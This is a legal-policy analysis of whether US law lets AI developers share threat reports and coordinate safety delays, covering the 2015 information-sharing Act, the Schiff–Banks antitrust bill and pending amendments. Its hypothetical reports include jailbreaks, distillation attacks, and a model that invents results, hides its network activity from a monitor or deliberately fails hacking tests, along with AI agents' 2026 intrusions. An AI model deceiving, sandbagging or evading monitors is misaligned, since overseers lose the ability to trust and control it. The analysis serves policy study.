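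The false accounts are the developer's strongest argument that the definitions cover its report. Checks on who may open an account look like security controls, and a way around them looks like a method of defeating a control. The definition of command and control also helps, because it covers unauthorised remote use of a system and does not mention damage. The developer still needs a cybersecurity purpose, and protecting its lead over a competitor is not one. Sharing how the attackers got their accounts would be safer than sharing what they asked the model.

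The exclusion covers only conduct that "solely" breaches a consumer term of service or licence. It probably does not apply to a company that sends millions of requests through a programming interface, because such a company is usually subject to commercial terms, and opening accounts with false identities may be fraud as well as a breach. Still, the exclusion suggests that Congress did not want disputes over terms of service to become cybersecurity matters, and a judge might interpret the rest of the definition with that in mind.

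### Danger to people and deception in tests

The Act's definitions do not cover a user who asks a model how to grow a dangerous pathogen, because the threat is to people rather than to information systems. They could apply if the plan also involves hacking. Agencies may use indicators to respond to a specific threat of death or serious injury, and a developer could misread this provision as covering a warning about a pathogen. It only limits how agencies use information that already qualifies as an indicator.

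The developer may still be able to warn its rival, but it would have to rely on the law as it stood before 2015. The Stored Communications Act may restrict disclosure of the user's questions because they are the contents of messages. If the user turns out to be a graduate student with a legitimate project, and two companies close her accounts because of the warning, she can sue over the disclosure, and the 2015 Act will not get the case dismissed.

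The Act's permission to monitor has the same limit. It lets companies scan information on their systems for cybersecurity purposes, which would not cover searching conversations for people who want to build weapons. A developer that runs such a search needs another legal basis, such as its users' consent. If the user got in through a stolen account, the developer could report the theft under the Act, but it should report the biological information separately.

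The sixth report comes from the developer's own tests. Suppose a model fails a task, invents a result and tells its operators that it succeeded. Nobody has made an unauthorised effort to harm a system. A lawyer could still argue that the tendency to deceive is an attribute of software that could help defeat a security control. How good that argument is depends on what the deception hides:

- If the model hides its network activity from a program that watches for break-outs, the argument is fairly strong, because that program protects other systems.
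- If the model deliberately fails a test of its hacking ability, and the developer would loosen its restrictions as a result, the argument is weaker but still plausible.
- If the model exaggerates the quality of its work, the argument fails.

The Act is more likely to cover a developer's report after a model has broken into a system. Its definition of a threat does not require a human attacker, so it probably covers the methods that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents used in the 2026 intrusions and the harm they caused. Whether it covers the models' reasoning is less clear, because an indicator must be "necessary" to describe or identify the threat. Other developers would learn most from that reasoning, and they would benefit most from a warning before any intrusion, when the Act is least likely to apply.

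### Personal information in chat logs

An AI misuse report may be harder to check for personal details than a phishing email shared by a bank, because it may be based on thousands of pages of conversation rather than one short message. People also tell chatbots a great deal about themselves and others.

The hacking group might paste a stolen staff directory into the model and ask which employees are likely to have administrator access. The request would show how the group chooses its targets, so the developer would have good reason to share it. The employees' names would not help a rival, so the developer must remove them. It could replace each name with a placeholder and leave the rest of the request unchanged.

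Personal information is harder to remove from other conversations. Someone may never give a name but mention a job, a small town and a rare illness, which together are enough to identify them. A filter that looks for names and email addresses would miss this. The duty to remove personal information depends on what the sender knows when it shares, so a developer that sends a log nobody has read may be better protected than one that read it carefully and missed a detail. Critics raised this objection to the knowledge standard in 2015, and the problem is more serious for long conversations than for server addresses.

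It is also unclear what a company "knows" when it uses software to review text. A court would probably find that a developer knew a passage was personal if a model flagged it and the developer sent it anyway. The answer is less obvious if the model processed the passage but failed to flag it.

Some resellers mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers, so a developer that shared all its logs from a suspicious account could give a competitor the conversations of people who had nothing to do with the attack. A competitor could usually learn what to look for from the number and timing of the requests, the links between accounts and a rewritten sample prompt, so the developer rarely needs to share the full logs.

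The six reports therefore raise different privacy problems. A report of a flaw that exposes weights contains no conversations, and a report of a test result need not include customer conversations. The developer can try a jailbreak on its own model and share the prompt without the chat in which it found it. The biological weapon report raises the most serious problem because the evidence is what the user wrote, and that user may have done nothing wrong.

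Congress may make it easier for companies to remove personal information. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), a version of Andrew Garbarino's bill to renew the Act, would expressly allow companies to use AI for this if they deploy it strictly for cybersecurity purposes. The Act already lets them use software for the task, so the change would mostly reassure them. Garbarino's original bill, introduced a day earlier as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Widespread Information Management for the Welfare of Infrastructure and Government Act* (2025), also allowed AI developed for those purposes. Under the later wording, a developer that wanted to use its general-purpose model to remove personal information from logs would probably have to set aside a copy for security work.

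### Reports that are dangerous to share

A company can send a malicious internet address to thousands of recipients with little risk, because other criminals cannot do much with it. Sharing a working jailbreak is riskier, because anyone who receives it can immediately use it on every model with the same weakness. A developer that fixes its own model and then circulates the prompt may expose competitors that have not yet fixed theirs.

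The hazard is greatest in the biological case. A developer may want to include the user's questions and the model's answers to show why the user is alarming, but the answers might contain steps that help someone make a weapon. The developer could make the report safer by describing how far the user seemed to have got and leaving out the method, but the rival receiving it would then have less to search for in its own logs.

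Developers also have to be careful with a flaw that exposes model weights, because they cannot recall a stolen copy the way a bank can change its passwords after a theft. A developer might reasonably want to fix its own systems before telling anyone else, even though a rival with the same flaw remains exposed in the meantime.

Reports of deception are less useful to criminals but much more useful to competitors. They may reveal that an unreleased model exists, what it can do and how the developer trained it. A rival probably most needs to know the training method, since it may be using the same one, but that is also what the developer would most like to keep secret. The antitrust exemption does not permit companies to exchange plans for future competition, so the developer should leave out the model's release date. Publishing the test could spoil it, because the questions may end up in the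 training data of later models.

The Act requires recipients to obey a sender's lawful restrictions, which helps when the information is sensitive. For example, two developers could agree that only a few named security staff may see a jailbreak. That would probably work between companies that know each other, but the Act does little to compensate a developer whose trade secret leaks.

The House text, by contrast, would have officials prioritise sending reports quickly to state and local governments and to owners and operators of critical infrastructure or AI when they update their procedures for handling reports. Read literally, that last group could include any business with a chatbot. Wide and fast distribution suits a malicious address, but a jailbreak should go first to the few companies that can fix it.

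### Proposals to cover distillation

CNAS proposed in March 2026 that Congress explicitly protect sharing information about distillation attempts. Its examples were unusual query patterns, abuse of a model's programming interface and coordinated extraction. This change would extend coverage to only the fourth of the six reports.

CNAS also wants the Act to cover defensive techniques and procedures explicitly. The existing definition of a defensive measure already includes both if they address a known or suspected cybersecurity threat or vulnerability, so the suggestion would add little by itself. Combined with the distillation proposal, it could protect a developer that shows a rival how to detect linked accounts.

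Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance told Roll Call in October that he could make a good argument that the current definitions cover "a lot of what we need for AI". He also said the Act would benefit from definitions "related to things like distillation attacks", which would bring the fourth report under the Act too. Daniel co-wrote the CNAS paper, so his proposal is not independent support for it. His first remark is at least as interesting, because he wants the text changed and still thinks companies can use much of it as it is.

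Neither proposal includes statutory wording, which would be difficult to draft. Many customers send a model large numbers of similar requests for legitimate reasons, such as testing it or sorting documents. Distillation differs because the customer plans to train a competing model, but the developer cannot see that plan in the traffic. A definition based on the plan would therefore be hard to apply while an attack is under way. A definition based on false identities and coordinated accounts would be easier to apply, but it would miss a competitor that distilled a model under its own name.

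If Congress added distillation only to the list of indicators, a report of it could be a valid indicator and still lack a cybersecurity purpose, because the Act defines that purpose in terms of threats and vulnerabilities. Congress would also have to change the definition of that purpose or define distillation as a threat.

The Act lets companies monitor for threats and share indicators despite conflicting privacy laws. Calling it a threat would let them use those powers in what is partly a commercial dispute. A developer might use them against a researcher who had broken its terms but done no harm. Limiting the definition to accounts obtained by fraud would reduce that risk.

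### What Section 1706 would change

Section 1706 of the House's 2027 defence bill has a better chance of becoming law than the other proposals because the House has already passed it. Representative Morgan Luttrell proposed adding Garbarino's bill to the defence bill in June 2026, according to the House Armed Services Committee's list of amendments (2026). The Record's *Extension of CISA 2015 info-sharing protections passes* reported that the version the House passed in July included Garbarino's bill.

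MeriTalk's description of Section 1706 matches the September 2025 text of Garbarino's bill on the main points, including a definition of AI, though the House may have changed details since. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Committee Advances Chairman Garbarino, Rep. Ogles Bills to Preserve Critical Cybersecurity Tools* (2025) says the bill updates the Act's definitions to include new "attack surfaces" (anything an attacker could try to get in through), such as AI.

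The 2025 text makes a modest change. It takes its definition of AI from a 2020 statute, and its definition of an indicator mentions AI only in the category for vulnerabilities, which would expressly include those that affect AI. A developer reporting a flaw that exposes its model's weights could point to that language, although the 2015 Act already covers the flaw.

The jailbreak report would benefit more. Once the Act states that AI can have security vulnerabilities, it is harder to argue that Congress had only ordinary software in mind. The text also adds "or compromise" to the phrase on the "defeat" of a security control. A prompt that gets past a refusal one time in twenty could be said to compromise the refusal even if it does not defeat it. But the text does not change the definition of a security control, so it would be no easier to count a refusal to discuss nerve agents as one. The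 report on a deceptive model would get the same small benefit and have the same problem.

The text does not change the definition of a cybersecurity threat or its terms-of-service exclusion. It therefore adds no specific coverage for distillation, which is the change CNAS and Daniel want most. It adds no coverage for the biological weapon report either.

| Report | The Act now | With the CNAS or Daniel proposal | With the 2025 text behind Section 1706 |
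|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking group | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Flaw that exposes weights | Covered | Covered | Covered, and more explicitly |
| Jailbreak | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable, with a stronger case |
| Distillation | Arguable | Covered | Arguable |
| Biological weapon | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Deceptive model | Usually outside | Usually outside | Usually outside, with a slightly stronger case for the exception |

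The AI provisions in the 2025 text affect what information developers receive much more than what they can safely send. They let the government give one-off access to classified information to people chosen by organisations that own or operate AI. This could help a developer learn that a foreign group is targeting it. The provisions also confirm that companies may use AI to carry out activities the Act authorises.

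A less prominent provision would require DHS to run an outreach plan that explains the Act's protections and lets companies report unclear policies, which might help with the arguable cases. An AI developer could use the plan to ask whether a model's refusal is a security control. DHS and DOJ can answer that question without waiting for Congress by adding AI examples to their guidance. The guidance would not bind a court, but it might be enough for a cautious lawyer to approve a report on a jailbreak or on false accounts.

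The biological weapon reports and most deception reports would need new legislation. Congress could widen "cybersecurity threat" to include them, but companies would then have the Act's broad powers to monitor and share private messages for purposes that have little to do with computer security. A separate category with its own purpose and privacy rules would be safer. The House defence bill contains a partial precedent. According to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, the bill would create a Defense Department programme to track AI incidents and vulnerabilities that arise from developing, testing or using AI systems. That description seems to include a model that deceives its testers, but the programme would cover only the department's own systems.

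Even the modest changes may not pass soon. The Senate's draft of the defence bill had no matching extension when the House voted. In mid-November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the whole bill's future uncertain.

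## The Schiff–Banks bill and the dispute over an antitrust exemption

The proposals to update the 2015 Act would adjust its definitions but keep its focus on computer security. The Schiff–Banks bill, introduced in the Senate in July 2026, instead lists dangers that AI could create, whether or not they involve an attack on a computer. It would exempt companies from antitrust law when they work together against those dangers, but it offers almost none of the 2015 Act's other protections.

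Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, sponsor the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. The bill takes its definitions of "non-federal entity" and "antitrust laws" from the 2015 Act, so the exemption covers companies, ISACs, and state and local governments, and it applies to federal antitrust law and to state laws consistent with it. The bill adds that these laws are consistent "to the extent they do not conflict", presumably so that nobody can avoid the exemption by suing under a state law worded slightly differently. That could matter in California, where a new state ban on monopolisation can be enforced from 2027, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

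Borrowing definitions from a law that keeps expiring is a little risky. If the 2015 Act lapses, the bill will refer to definitions that are no longer in force. A court would probably apply them as they stood when Congress passed the bill, but Congress could avoid the problem by copying the definitions into the bill.

### The six covered risks

Companies can use the exemption only to deal with a "covered artificial intelligence security risk". The term means the potential for AI to do one or more of these things:

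- let a "covered nation" (China, Russia, North Korea or Iran), or a company it controls, significantly threaten national security by stealing, distilling, weaponising, developing or deploying AI
- substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon
- disrupt critical infrastructure, or cause its operators to lose control of it, in a way likely to have a significant effect on security or public health and safety
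- substantially reduce people's ability to oversee, contain or shut down the AI, including through deceptive or evasive activity
- improve itself, or substantially help other AI to improve autonomously, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the dangers above
- be open to unauthorised access that creates a substantial risk of any of those dangers or benefits a covered nation

Because the definition refers to AI's "potential", a developer does not have to point to an attacker, an intrusion or a weak security control. If tests show that a model hides its activity from a monitoring program, the developer can warn a rival before the model has broken into anything. The threshold is still fairly high, since a model that exaggerates the quality of its work probably doesn't "substantially" reduce anyone's control over it.

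The self-improvement category covers only improvements that create a risk of losing control. For example, if a model redesigned its successor's training and in doing so removed a safeguard that lets staff shut the successor down, the developer could share that discovery. Speeding up the developer's research would not qualify by itself.

The first category covers theft and also AI that a covered nation develops in secret, so two American developers could compare what they know about a Chinese company's hidden training run even if the company had copied nothing from them.

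The list mostly excludes distillation by American or European competitors. Such distillation counts only if it creates a substantial risk of one of the other listed dangers, and copying a model to build a customer service chatbot would not. This limit keeps the exemption out of ordinary commercial disputes. But early in an attack, a developer that has found suspicious accounts may not yet know who controls them, and so may not know whether the exemption applies.

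### Sharing information and help

The sharing exemption lets two or more non-federal entities exchange information about a covered risk or help each other deal with it. Help includes software, hardware, data and staff, so a large developer could lend a startup the chips it needs to test its model for dangerous abilities. The entities must act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with the risk.

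A company that receives information must use it for that purpose and have reasonable internal controls against other uses. If a developer warns a rival about a flaw in an unreleased model and the rival passes the report to its product team, the rival may lose the exemption, but the developer would keep its own.

The bill's sharing exemption does not permit price fixing, dividing markets, monopolising, boycotts or exchanging price and cost information. The 2015 Act has the same list but adds exchanging customer lists and plans for future competition. An AI developer may need to share something close to both, because a list of accounts it suspects of distillation is in a sense a customer list, and a warning about an unreleased model reveals part of a business plan. The bill omits these two items, which makes such warnings safer to send. But the omission also removes an explicit ban on exchanging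 information that rivals could use to coordinate, so preventing coordination depends more on the exclusive purpose test.

### Agreements to delay or limit a model

The bill also has a delay exemption, which has no counterpart in the 2015 Act. Companies may agree to delay or otherwise limit the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing or evaluation of AI if their only purpose is to reduce covered risks. Before they start, they must write to the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division and describe the specific risk and the planned restriction.

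Suppose two developers discover that their newest models can help a novice make a nerve agent. Each wants another 60 days to build safeguards but expects to lose customers if the other releases first. The bill would let them agree to delay both releases for 60 days. They would have to notify the Justice Department but would not need its approval or have to wait for an answer, so the delay could begin the same day.

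The delay exemption could cover more than release dates. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have avoided discussing how to counter distillation, and an agreement to cut off a reseller that runs thousands of false accounts might count as a boycott. The bill's list of forbidden conduct applies only to the sharing exemption, so if the companies notified the Justice Department first, they could argue that cutting off the reseller was exempt because it was "limiting" the use of AI.

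The sponsors' one-page summary, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, from the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, lists boycotts and market allocation as conduct that stays illegal but does not mention that the bill's list covers only sharing. Its description of what companies can do includes sharing threat information and assistance but omits delays. It also describes advance notice as required for "any coordinated action", whereas the bill requires notice only for a delay or limit.

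The bill would keep the notices secret. It exempts them from FOIA, bars the department from releasing them at its own discretion, and allows the department to use them only in deciding whether to seek an injunction. Some secrecy is justified, since a notice might describe how an unreleased model could help someone make a weapon. But customers might never learn that two companies had agreed to hold back a product, and the bill appears to prevent the department from publishing even the companies' names or the length of the delay.

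### What the companies have to prove

The exemption is an "affirmative defence", so a company has to prove it qualifies. It must show that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for an exclusive purpose. The bill treats a purpose as exclusive if no more than "an insubstantial part" of the action served any other purpose.

This could be hard to prove in a distillation case, because stopping the attack protects both national security and the developer's lead. Postponing a launch may also benefit a company commercially, by saving money on computing and letting it sell its existing model for longer. A plaintiff would ask for internal emails, and a sales manager's message welcoming the delay could keep the case going for months, even if the safety team had made the decision.

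The 2015 Act is easier on companies than the Schiff–Banks bill. Its antitrust exemption requires a cybersecurity purpose, but not an exclusive one, and does not expressly put the burden of proof on the company. The Act also requires courts to promptly dismiss lawsuits over sharing, which the bill does not.

Schnabel and Crane, who make a detailed case for the bill in Just Security, think these conditions make abuse highly unlikely. But the conditions also weaken one of the main arguments for the bill, that company lawyers need certainty. Lawyers now have to predict how a court would weigh an agreement's benefits and harms. Under the bill, they would instead have to predict whether a court would find the agreement's commercial benefits insubstantial.

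The Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction against conduct that violates antitrust law. The exemption would not protect companies that failed to prove their purpose. Even if they proved it, the court could stop them if the Attorney General showed that their conduct was reasonably likely to increase covered AI risks overall.

In the nerve agent example, the Attorney General might argue that a 60-day delay would help a Chinese developer catch up, since AI development by a covered nation can itself be a covered risk. The court would then have to weigh the danger of an early release against the danger of a smaller lead, and both are hard to measure. Only the Attorney General could make this argument, so subscribers suing for damages could not defeat the exemption by showing that a sincere delay had made the world less safe.

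### How much of the 2015 Act the bill copies

The bill copies the antitrust exemption and leaves out most of the other protections.

| Subject | 2015 Act | Schiff–Banks bill |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust | Exempts sharing and assistance between private entities | Exempts sharing and assistance between non-federal entities, and agreements to delay or limit AI |
| Other lawsuits over sharing | Courts must promptly dismiss them if the company met the conditions | No protection |
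| FOIA | Exempts indicators and defensive measures that companies share with the government | Exempts only notices of a delay or limit and related submissions |
| Privacy | Overrides conflicting privacy laws, but companies must remove certain personal information | No override and no duty to remove anything |
| Use by regulators | Agencies may not use shared information to regulate lawful activity, with narrow exceptions | The Justice Department may use notices only for injunctions; no limit on the use of other information |
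| Government as recipient | Companies may report to any federal agency, with DHS as the main channel | The Justice Department receives notices; no channel for threat reports |
| Forbidden exchanges | Price fixing, market division, monopolising, boycotts, and exchanges of price or cost information, customer lists or competitive plans | The same list without customer lists and competitive plans, and only for the sharing exemption |
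| Expiry | 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it | None |

A developer could rely on both laws for the same report, so the omissions matter most when the 2015 Act does not apply. The next table covers the same six reports that a developer might send to a rival.

| Report | Does the bill's antitrust exemption apply? | Main legal risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking group's accounts | Yes, if the model could substantially help with offensive cyber weapons | Little, because the 2015 Act also covers the report |
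| Flaw that exposes a model's weights | Yes, if access creates a substantial risk or benefits a covered nation | Little, because the 2015 Act also covers the report |
| Jailbreak | Depends on what the jailbreak obtains, but one that gives serious help with a biological weapon qualifies | Communications law, if the report includes a customer's chat |
| Distillation attack | Yes, if a covered nation is behind it and the threat is significant | Communications law, and doubt about the developer's commercial motive |
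| User who wants a biological weapon | Yes, if the model could substantially help | Communications law and a lawsuit by the user |
| Model that deceives its operators | Yes, if it substantially reduces their control | Regulators, lawsuits and loss of trade secrets |

The bill would cover nearly all of these reports, including the two that fit the 2015 Act worst. But antitrust law is probably not the main thing stopping a developer from reporting in those two cases. A user whom the developer names for asking about a pathogen can still sue, and a regulator can still investigate a developer that admits its model deceived its staff. The bill would not have affected OpenAI's notices to the victims of its agents in 2026, because telling a victim about an intrusion is not an agreement with a competitor.

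### Latta's House text and the defence bill

Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, had already tried to add a similar exemption to the House's annual defence bill. His proposal of 18 June, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), has almost the same six risks, the same burden of proof and the same secrecy for notices. It differs from the Senate bill in ways that would matter to a company's lawyers:

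| Subject | Latta's June amendment | Schiff–Banks bill |
|---|---|---|
| What the delay exemption covers | Exchanging information or assistance to coordinate a delay or limit | Coordinating or entering into an agreement to delay or limit |
| Who receives notice | The Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | The head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division |
| Who can seek an injunction | Either agency | The Attorney General |
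| What defeats the exemption besides failure of proof | Either agency determines that the companies acted in bad faith or were unreasonably anticompetitive | The Attorney General shows in court that overall AI risk would probably rise, which defeats it only for an injunction |

Under Latta's text, two developers could discuss a joint delay, but it is less clear whether the exemption would cover the agreement that followed. The agencies' role is a bigger problem for the developers because the text, read literally, removes the exemption as soon as either agency determines that they acted in bad faith, and a private plaintiff might then rely on that determination. Few developers would want to rely on such an exemption for a joint delay.

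On 23 July, the day after the House passed its defence bill, Latta introduced a separate House bill with George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and seven other members. The House sent it to the Judiciary Committee, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). In late August, FastDemocracy's bill tracker still showed no further action (*Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, 2026). The timing suggests that the defence bill passed without Latta's amendment, though sponsors sometimes pursue both routes at once.

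The Senate sponsors also tried to add an exemption to the defence bill. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow one earlier in the year, before negotiations. The word "sought" in the headline implies that they had since lost it. Lawmakers were still negotiating the final text in November, according to Defense Daily's *Industry Groups ‘Urge’ Congress To Block Stock Buyback Restriction*, so either version could in principle have returned. If neither does, the sponsors will have to start again in January.

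### Whether antitrust fears block useful sharing

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak and suspects that it also works on a rival's model. She knows whom to call there, but her company's lawyers must first approve the call, and their answer depends on exactly what she plans to say. Schnabel and Crane argue that the law is too uncertain for lawyers to give researchers general permission for such calls, and that a busy researcher may not bother to ask.

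Companies can ask the government in advance whether an arrangement is lawful, by seeking a business review letter from the Justice Department or an advisory opinion from the FTC. Schnabel and Crane object that both often take months. That is far too slow for the jailbreak, but a company could seek one letter for a standing programme and then use it for hundreds of exchanges. Schnabel and Crane also think that another procedure, under a law on joint research, suits formal contracts better than quick calls between researchers. Companies lost some general reassurance in late 2024, when the agencies withdrew their guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors.

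The evidence that lawyers block sharing comes mostly from people who want the law changed. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all publicly suggested that antitrust concerns are a barrier, and some of their employees say so off the record. In 2024 the Institute for Law & AI predicted that cautious company lawyers were unlikely to allow much cooperation between ordinary employees. Within about a year, the Forum's members had signed their sharing agreement, and OpenAI and Anthropic had tested each other's models. The prediction was too pessimistic about formal arrangements, though it may still be right about informal calls between employees. Schnabel and Crane accept that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation.

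Antitrust officials mostly think companies can share safety information without an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division under President Biden, says the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security, according to Mondaq. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, suggested in September that existing law was sufficient and said that any AI developer with a concern "would get a meeting". Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

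The two sides agree on most of the law on sharing technical warnings. They disagree about whether an official's assurance is enough when customers and competitors can sue for three times their losses. A customer would struggle to show that one developer harmed her by telling another about a jailbreak. The legal risk therefore seems small, and the bill would mainly help companies whose lawyers still worry about that risk.

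### Agreements to slow down

The legal case for an exemption is much stronger for joint delays, because courts may treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal in itself, without weighing its benefits. So a company has good reason to worry about joining one, however carefully it words the agreement.

Schnabel and Crane use distillation as an example. Anthropic gave only trusted partners access to a preview of its Mythos model, and OpenAI initially did the same with GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Limiting access gives attackers less opportunity to copy a model through distillation. But if three developers have similar models and one releases its model to everyone, attackers can distil that one instead. All three would have to restrict access for the restriction to work.

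The lead they would be protecting is short. Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, told Congress that foreign developers used to take 12 to 18 months to match American models and now take four to six, partly because of distillation. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that models anyone can download trailed closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months in 2025. A joint two-month restriction could therefore make a noticeable difference. It would also deprive customers of the best models during that time, which is the kind of harm antitrust law exists to prevent.

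Companies might also agree to give the government more time to test models before release. The administration's executive order asks for a voluntary 30-day review, although earlier reports mentioned 90 days. A developer that offered 90 days alone would fall behind its competitors. An agreement among all developers to offer 90 days would prevent this, but a court could see it as a joint limit on output.

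Safety is a weak defence in such cases. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The court held that competitors may not justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful. An AI developer that says competition makes companies release models too early makes a similar argument.

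The issue became public on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to coordinate the pace of AI development. Amodei wrote that the government should help, or at least issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed that day. Altman welcomed consistent federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to begin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). His policy chief, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI's existing talks with Anthropic and Google did not require either.

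The two companies may have had different activities in mind. Without an exemption, developers take on much less antitrust risk by discussing test methods than by agreeing on when to train the next model. The requests also seem to have grown. In October, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

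Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots filed a proposed class action in federal court in California. They allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google illegally agreed to slow down, which would reduce the value of paid subscriptions. They acknowledge that AI may be dangerous but object to the alleged agreement, according to Legal 500.

The subscribers have a difficult case. Public posts in support of an essay are weak evidence of an agreement, and the subscribers will also have to show that any agreement harmed them. In a separate case over Google's search deals, Judge Rita Lin dismissed consumers' claims because they had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have been available. The AI subscribers may need to show that better models would have appeared sooner without an agreement.

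Still, the lawsuit is good evidence for Schnabel and Crane's point about private plaintiffs, because the plaintiffs sued within a week of a public discussion about safety. The Schiff–Banks bill might not have helped the companies even if it had been law, because the delay exemption would not have applied if they had made the alleged agreement without notifying the Justice Department.

### The objection that an exemption protects large companies

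FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies would use both to keep out competitors. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that he doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for both. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*, citing The Hill, reported that some lawmakers and smaller technology companies have similar concerns.

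Ferguson's objection is strongest when the two measures are combined. If the leading developers only agreed to pause, they would gain little, because a smaller competitor could use the time to catch up. But they could agree on expensive safety tests and then persuade the government to require the same tests of everyone, including startups that might not be able to afford them as the leaders could.

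The objection is much weaker against the sharing exemption. A startup gains nothing when Google and OpenAI are afraid to compare lists of fraudulent accounts. The bill would let startups share information on the same terms as large developers, but it would not require large developers to include them.

Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor as FTC chair, has argued that existing laws already deal with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products". Her argument implies that the government can make a company fix or withdraw a dangerous model without any agreement among competitors. That may work for a model already on sale, but it helps less with one still in training, when companies may know about a danger that no customer has encountered.

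Kanter distinguishes sharing threat information, which he considers lawful, from an exemption that might shelter a cartel. Many antitrust specialists seem to agree. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of them for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November, whether competitors that slow down for safety need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. One said that industries have long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another preferred regulation, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the incentives to protect the public. The panel was small, and the Chamber did not name the specialists it quoted.

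Regulation would avoid part of the antitrust problem. If the law required every developer to allow 90 days of government testing, no developer would need an agreement with a competitor to protect its position. Congress would have to set the length of the delay, which the Schiff–Banks bill leaves to the companies.

### The 2014 policy statement as an alternative

The Justice Department and the FTC faced a simpler version of this dispute before the 2015 Act, when company lawyers were worried about antitrust law and sharing bills had stalled in Congress. The agencies could explain how they would enforce existing law without waiting for Congress, and in April 2014 they issued a joint policy statement saying that antitrust law was not, and should not be, "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing".

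An attacker's address or a malware signature can help companies defend themselves but reveals little about their prices, output, costs, customers or strategy. The statement therefore concluded that properly designed exchanges of such information were unlikely to harm competition and could bring substantial security benefits.

The statement did not bind private plaintiffs or prevent claims under state law, so some doubt remained. Congress passed the 2015 Act 20 months later. The Act's antitrust exemption mainly gave companies legal certainty, and Schnabel and Crane concede that it may not have changed much about what companies could lawfully do.

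A similar statement on AI could help fairly soon by making clear that the agencies will not normally object when developers exchange jailbreaks, descriptions of fraudulent accounts or methods of detecting distillation. Private plaintiffs could still sue, but courts can treat agency guidance as persuasive, as Mondaq notes. The statement might be enough for a researcher who wants to share a jailbreak quickly.

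Model behaviour reports would be harder to cover. A warning that a training method makes models deceptive is technical, but it also reveals how the developer builds its product. The agencies would have to say how much of that detail companies may exchange. The 2014 statement offers little help because it deals with information such as malware signatures, which rarely reveal anything about the victim's products.

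The 2014 approach is least useful for agreements on the pace of development. The agencies were able to reassure companies about sharing technical information because it had little to do with output, whereas an agreement to delay a model is directly about output. The agencies could promise not to challenge certain delays, but only Congress can create an exemption. Such a promise would not bind the subscribers who sued in September, and a later administration could withdraw it.

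The government has several opportunities to issue guidance. In April 2026 the Trump administration pledged to help companies coordinate against distillation attacks. In July the Justice Department and the FTC were revising their withdrawn guidelines on collaboration between competitors, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and others asked the agencies to address AI security. In September the Justice Department was reportedly considering guidance on AI safety, and Woodward mentioned the 2014 statement when discussing it. The agencies do not appear to have issued any such guidance by early December.

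## Laws that require incident reports

The 2015 Act, the Frontier Model Forum's agreement and the Schiff–Banks bill all make sharing voluntary, so a developer can choose to say nothing. Legislators can also require reports. Congress did this for cyberattacks in 2022, and California, New York and the European Union have since done it for AI. These laws can compel a report from a developer that would otherwise stay silent, but what it must report depends on how each law defines an incident.

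### The 2022 law on cyberattacks

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (the 2022 Act) directs CISA to write a rule requiring companies in critical industries to report serious cyberattacks. Congress passed it after ransomware and attacks through suppliers exposed gaps in what the government could see, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Advances CIRCIA Reporting Rule Toward 2026 Deadline* (2026). Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In May 2021, a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a major fuel pipeline to the East Coast. A company that pays a ransom usually doesn't want its customers to hear about it. The 2015 Act had reduced the legal risk of telling the government but gave such a company no particular reason to do so.

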